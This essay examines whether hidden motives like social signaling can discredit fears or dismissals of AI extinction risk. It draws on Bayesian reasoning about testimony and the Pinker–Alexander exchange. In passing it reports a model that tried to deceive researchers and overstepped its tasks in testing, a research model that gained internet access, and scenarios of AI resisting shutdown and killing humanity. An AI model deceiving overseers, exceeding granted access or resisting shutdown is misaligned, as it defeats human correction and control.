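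This makes it less likely that people warn of extinction to please the general public, since warnings about jobs would please it more. They could still be seeking the approval of a smaller group, such as other AI researchers. The evidence is indirect because respondents judged which messages would move them to act, not what they thought of someone who gave those warnings. The method also measures only the relative appeal of messages, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

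Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, partly in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks. A campaigner who took this advice would change the message to suit the audience without changing their own beliefs. To detect signaling, researchers would have to compare what the same people say in public with what they say anonymously. Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to a claim about signaling when they describe engagement with prominent social issues as "an important social signifier" for World Guardians, their name for a group of voters who tend to be affluent and socially progressive. They don't examine that claim in the message test.

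People who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms such as bias often treat each other as rivals for attention. Reed Albergotti (2026), for example, warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blindly believing talk of extinction means missing real risks to jobs and society. If each worry were mainly a way to show loyalty to one camp, people who took up one should tend to drop the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

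So most people don't seem to treat the two worries as signs of belonging to opposing camps. But the participants were survey respondents from the general public, with no reputation in either camp to protect, and the finding may not hold for activists or researchers who have one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that the study doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding and regulators' attention.

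Jones complains that Coxon gave few details about how AI would kill everyone, and that others offered round numbers such as 10 or 20 percent. But a resignation post is a poor place for a detailed argument, and round numbers are reasonable for a rough guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers more systematic evidence from a survey of 111 AI experts. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and resist being switched off. So at least 57 percent (78 − 21) agreed without having heard of one of the main arguments for concern.

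The least concerned experts knew the least about the arguments about AI risk. They may have dismissed the subject to avoid looking foolish, but the same pattern would appear if learning the arguments persuades people, or if people don't study dangers they already think are imaginary. Some experts who agreed with the concern may have been thinking of other catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI. The survey shows that many professionals hold opinions about AI risk without knowing much of the debate, but it can't show why.

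### What people have given up

A costly signal may be better evidence of sincerity than words, but only if insincere people wouldn't send it. According to Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon still has a stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his resignation is hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic.

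It is easier to explain as an investment in reputation. In the earlier example, an insincere person wouldn't take on unpaid work that was a burden of 6 for a reputation worth 4. If the reputation were worth 8, they would gain 2, and the work would no longer distinguish sincere people from insincere ones. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, which could be worth a great deal to someone starting a career as a critic of the industry. But he could hardly have counted on that when he resigned, and most people who quit a job on principle don't get that attention.

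Judging sincerity by what people sacrifice also has a weakness that follows from the theory itself. Simler and Hanson expect people to make sacrifices as signals, so a sacrifice can separate committed people from those who merely talk, but not sincere people from those who badly want to seem sincere. A sacrifice kept secret would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom learn of one.

Companies' sacrifices are harder still to interpret. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Akshay Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, passed on a report that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in testing. OpenAI gave up the income from a major new product, but it had released three other models in September, and customers might have abandoned one that lied to them. An ordinary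 firm with no fear of human extinction could have made the same choice.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Idle computers are expensive, so the pause is stronger evidence of concern than a statement would be. But it lasted less than two weeks, and the company had to regain control of its systems in any case. Both decisions also came from an organisation, where some people may have feared a catastrophe and others a lawsuit.

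In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. For most people, signing required about as little sacrifice as the badge in the earlier example, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. It required more from a safety researcher with friends at Anthropic or hopes of working there, and such a signature is some evidence against loyalty to the community as a motive. The statement is a poor measure of concern about AI risk in particular, because the signers included accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web.

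Dismissal is harder to test this way, since a person can ignore a danger without giving anything up. The equivalent of Coxon's resignation would be a sceptic losing money or a job by refusing to join in the alarm. There may be such sceptics, but those who write columns for a sympathetic audience haven't made that sacrifice.

### One person's reasons for changing his mind

In *The Education of a Doomer*, Fernando Borretti (2026) describes how he went from excitement about AI to extreme concern. For most topics, he gives his old belief, his reason for it, and what changed his mind. He had assumed that people would find new work after AI, as they did after earlier automation. Then he began to think about politics, and concluded that people the economy doesn't need can't pressure a government by striking. He had also expected engineers to make AI safe by trial and error, but he lost confidence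 in this as companies came to rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and as serious cases of misbehaviour became more common. He had taken for granted that people would want to stay in control, but gradually changed his mind as he saw more and more of them let AI write for them and settle their arguments.

Much of this concerns people losing power rather than dying, so Borretti is only partly an example of someone worried about AI risk. The reasons he gives may also not be what changed his mind, since the men in the photograph experiment sincerely explained choices they had never made. But he had something to lose by changing his mind. He writes that he grew up dreaming of future technologies, and that AI was the first thing in his life to make them seem close. His reasons also imply that anyone who worries because of them should worry less if serious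 misbehaviour became rarer as AI improved, while someone who worried mainly to impress others would have no reason to change until the others did.

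## Whether a motive can count against a belief

Suppose a man fears AI mainly because the fear impresses his friends. AI might still kill him, since his friends' approval has no effect on what AI systems can do. Someone who concludes from his motive that the danger is imaginary commits the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it.

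The writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake in an essay from the 1940s, which Futility Closet (2023) quotes at length. Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. The way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic, not to study his wishes. Psychology has an error to explain only if the arithmetic is wrong. Lewis called the habit of skipping this check "Bulverism", after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his mother dismiss his father's claim about triangles by telling him he said it because he was a man.

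A reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's further point that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Bulverists claim to have reasons for their own beliefs but attribute their opponents' beliefs only to other causes. Lewis argued that if hidden causes discredit every belief, they discredit Freudianism and Marxism too, and if they discredit only some beliefs, people need another way to tell which. Simler and Hanson's theory faces the same difficulty because it applies to nearly everyone, including them.

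### Bias on every side

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Alexander argues that naming a bias seldom helps, even when the bias is real, because a critic can find one for any side. People might want a moon colony because of decades of science fiction, or because aerospace companies lobby for one. They might oppose it because humans innately like forests and grassland, or because they are Democrats and President Trump supports it. Listing these biases doesn't show whether the colony is a good idea.

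In September 2026, accounts on Twitter accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026) replied in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation for self-interested reasons, though he granted that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

Alexander also points out that the people with the most at stake are often the best informed. He imagines King Edward debating with a Jew whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has much more to lose, but that would be a terrible reason to discount his opinion. Employees of AI companies are in a similar position, since they have a lot of money at stake and see new systems before anyone else. A critic can call them biased or well informed, and will be tempted to choose whichever helps the critic's argument.

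In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross reviewed evidence that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. They think this is partly because people judge others by what they do and what they stand to gain, but look for their own bias by introspection, which can't detect unconscious bias. The theory of hidden motives predicts this result, which also suggests that most readers of *The Elephant in the Brain* will apply the theory to their opponents.

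Alexander makes some exceptions. He thinks it is fair to mention a bias that would surprise the listener, such as a manufacturer running the trial of its own drug. It also helps if someone has measured the bias, or if the listener could turn to a less biased source. He most favours people examining their own biases. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he has met tried to hurt him, so he reads communist books and looks for the best arguments in them.

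### Whether signaling explains too much

Critics also object that signaling can explain any behaviour and its opposite. A researcher who warns about AI can be said to want attention, and one who says nothing can be said to fear ridicule. Karl Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He argued that Freud's and Alfred Adler's theories could each explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child. Evidence supports a theory only if the theory made that evidence more likely than its rivals did, so neither outcome supports a theory that fits both equally well.

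Most of the motive explanations that people offer for opinions about AI are too vague to be proved wrong, but a theorist can avoid this problem by making specific predictions. For example, the theory of costly signals predicts that more insincere people will take up unpaid work for a cause as the reward for it rises, and the theory would be wrong if they didn't. And since only people whom the audience already trusts can safely countersignal by playing down their worry, newcomers who want acceptance in a group that worries about AI should express the worry more insistently than respected members do. If newcomers were consistently more relaxed, that would count against the explanation.

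### How a motive affects testimony

Lewis's advice to do the sum assumes that people can do it. Most people can't check whether a training method will produce an AI that seeks power, and earlier survey evidence suggested that even many AI experts don't know the main arguments. People who can't check this themselves have to rely on what others tell them, so it matters why those others say it.

Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) starts from a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Two perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Each treats the other's opinion as evidence of whatever the other has seen. Real people often disagree, and Cowen and Hanson think this is mostly because each assumes he reasons better than the other,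 a presumption he would condemn in anyone else. They conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception. If they are right, a sceptic who meets a well-informed person worried about AI needs some reason to dismiss that person's opinion as less reliable than his own, and a motive could be such a reason.

Suppose a listener gives a claim about AI risk a 10 percent chance of being true, and an expert would assert it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, the expert asserts 90 of the 100 true ones and 180 of the 900 false ones. Since 90 of these 270 assertions are true, hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to 33 percent. Now suppose the expert gains so much from sounding the alarm that the probability of asserting a false claim is 0.8. The expert still asserts 90 true claims but now asserts 720 false ones,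 so hearing one of these 810 assertions should raise the estimate to only 11 percent.

The motive removes most of the testimony's weight, but it gives listeners no reason to lower their estimate below the original 10 percent. They would have a reason only if the expert were more likely to assert the claim when it was false than when it was true. The motive counts against the belief in the sense that someone who had already moved to 33 percent should come back down on learning of it. The calculation assumes that the original 10 percent had a different source. If it came from other experts with the same motive, it was already too high.

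The same holds for a motivated denial. Suppose an expert denies the claim with probability 0.9 if it is false and 0.2 if it is true. A denial then lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent (20 of 830 denials). Now suppose the expert owns shares in an AI company and would deny a true claim with probability 0.8. A denial then lowers the estimate only to 9 percent (80 of 890), but the shares are no reason to raise it above 10 percent.

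These figures are the same whether the expert is lying or self-deceived. Self-deception may even do more harm, because the listener sees no sign of a lie and keeps using 0.2 when the right figure is 0.8.

A motive can also make testimony stronger. An employee who would suffer for raising the alarm might have a 50 percent chance of doing so if the danger is real, but only a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Hearing that employee's warning should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 74 percent. For the same reason, Hubinger's agreement with Coxon while still working at Anthropic would be impressive if he had more to lose by it than to gain.

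Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share a motive. Two experts without the motive who had reached their views independently would together raise the estimate to 69 percent, but two with the motive would raise it only to about 12 percent. In *Bias and interpersonal skepticism*, Pasnau argues that many kinds of bias undermine what people can know from one another, and that the problem is even harder to solve than philosophers had recognised.

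### How large the effect is

The result depends on whether the motive raises 0.2 to 0.8 or only to 0.25. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander offers some evidence about financial motives, starting with people who don't have them. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Alexander also looks at what people said before they had the motive. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

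The second test is better, because shares in a company can't have caused an opinion that Amodei held years before the company existed. The survey shows that outsiders are worried, but to measure the effect of money, researchers would have to compare them with equally knowledgeable insiders and account for people who join a company like Anthropic because they are already worried. Neither test provides much evidence about signaling, since an academic can want admiration as much as an executive does, and in 2013 Amodei was talking to people who would have respected his concern.

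Even a speaker with no bad motive can only testify to what he knows. The AI critic Gary Marcus rejects talk of extinction by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he defended Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon can report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because he spent about three years there, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. A listener who completely trusts Coxon's account of his colleagues' fears still has to decide whether the colleagues are right.

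### Finding a motive in oneself

Philosophers have mostly discussed a different case, in which people discover an irrelevant cause of their own belief. G. A. Cohen, for example, accepted a distinction he had learned at Oxford between two kinds of truth, and noticed that he would probably have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard. He still found the arguments for the distinction convincing, but people who had studied at Harvard were convinced by the arguments against it.

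Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that such a discovery alone gives someone much reason to lose confidence in a belief. When they should become less confident, he thinks the reason is usually more familiar, such as disagreement among equally capable people. Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), proposes that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means setting aside the reasoning that is in doubt. Lacking proof of their own reliability isn't enough, since nobody has such proof for all their beliefs at once.

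Someone who realises that she began to fear AI because her friends did should ask how her friends came to fear it. If they follow the evidence well, their influence was good. If they would have frightened her whatever the evidence, their fear doesn't support her belief, and she has to see what other support it has. *The Elephant in the Brain* can't show which is true. It gives her a general reason to be less sure of her opinions about AI, but she would have the same reason if her friends had taught her to dismiss the danger.

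### Arguments and selected evidence

If a listener can check an argument or an experiment, the motive of whoever offers it doesn't change its strength as evidence. Suppose a company that benefits from alarm publishes a test that gives a certain result with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A listener who gives the claim a 10 percent chance, runs the test and gets that result can raise the estimate to 33 percent, whatever the company's reasons for publishing the test. The company's motive can matter if the listener has to take its word for the result.

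But checking each piece of evidence doesn't protect anyone against selective reporting. The Less Wrong essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that comes up heads 99 percent of the time. In 10,000 flips it will still come up tails about 100 times, and someone who reports only those flips can make it look biased toward tails without saying anything false. Similarly, a campaigner could publish only the tests in which an AI deceived someone, and a company only those in which the AI behaved well. A listener who knows the motive can ask how many tests were run.

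Knowing the motive can even lower the listener's estimate below 10 percent, though only indirectly. If the reporter wanted to show as many tails as possible and could find only five in 10,000 flips, the coin lands heads even more than 99 percent of the time. Similarly, if capable people with a strong incentive to argue for a danger produce only weak arguments, that is some evidence that no better ones exist. The weakness of the case is the evidence against the claim, and the motive only makes it likely that someone has looked for a stronger case.

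### Pinker and Alexander

A dispute between Alexander and Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, contains both kinds of criticism. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or of promoting others who said, that people are "only scared of AI because we're male", that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. These claims would all be attempts to explain the fear without addressing whether it is justified. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate as a spectator sport and denied that he had ever called Alexander names. He stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous, which he said was an attack on an idea and not on a person. That distinction is fair, but he still needs an argument that the scenarios are preposterous.

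Pinker had been less careful about the distinction before. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced a passage in which he complained that people worried about AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. Readers can check that complaint by looking at the steps. But he also remarked that these people share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements, and the membership doesn't affect whether the steps are sound.

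In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" but promises to answer his arguments first. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a quantity of power that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and other primates. The AIs that translate best, he says, also tend to be the best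 at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

None of this depends on why Pinker is a sceptic. Alexander's examples are a good reply to the idea that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to AI, but a weaker one to the point about experiments, because the most striking example, an unreleased OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, is in mathematics, where progress doesn't depend on laboratory work. The examples also don't show what a more intelligent AI would want. Michael Shermer introduced a podcast interview with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and better test scores can't answer that question.

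Alexander also reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 then managed easily. In 2023 he doubted that ChatGPT would improve exponentially. This record is evidence of how often Pinker expects AI to stall when it doesn't, so it should reduce the weight of his next forecast, but it doesn't weaken his arguments. Citing it criticizes Pinker himself without attributing a motive to him. Alexander then says that Pinker seems to be "just being stubborn". Lewis would not have objected to this order, because Alexander tries to show that Pinker was wrong before explaining why.

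Pinker returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker mocks the scenario with a line from a comic song about nuclear war, but he doesn't attribute it to a motive. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that the scenario's authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, then about six weeks away. The date could mislead readers, because 2027 was their date for the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the deaths come about three years later.

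In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismisses Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". This is a claim about where the numbers came from. If it is true, the numbers should hardly change anyone's mind, but the real probability could still be higher or lower than Alexander thinks. Robbins also reports Pinker's argument that AI couldn't easily do without humans, because they produce the chips and electricity it needs. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. In her summary, Alexander answers that people will hand over that power themselves. The scenario Pinker quotes allows for the dependence, since its AI kills people only after covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Pinker's argument therefore works only if people would stop an AI before it got that far.
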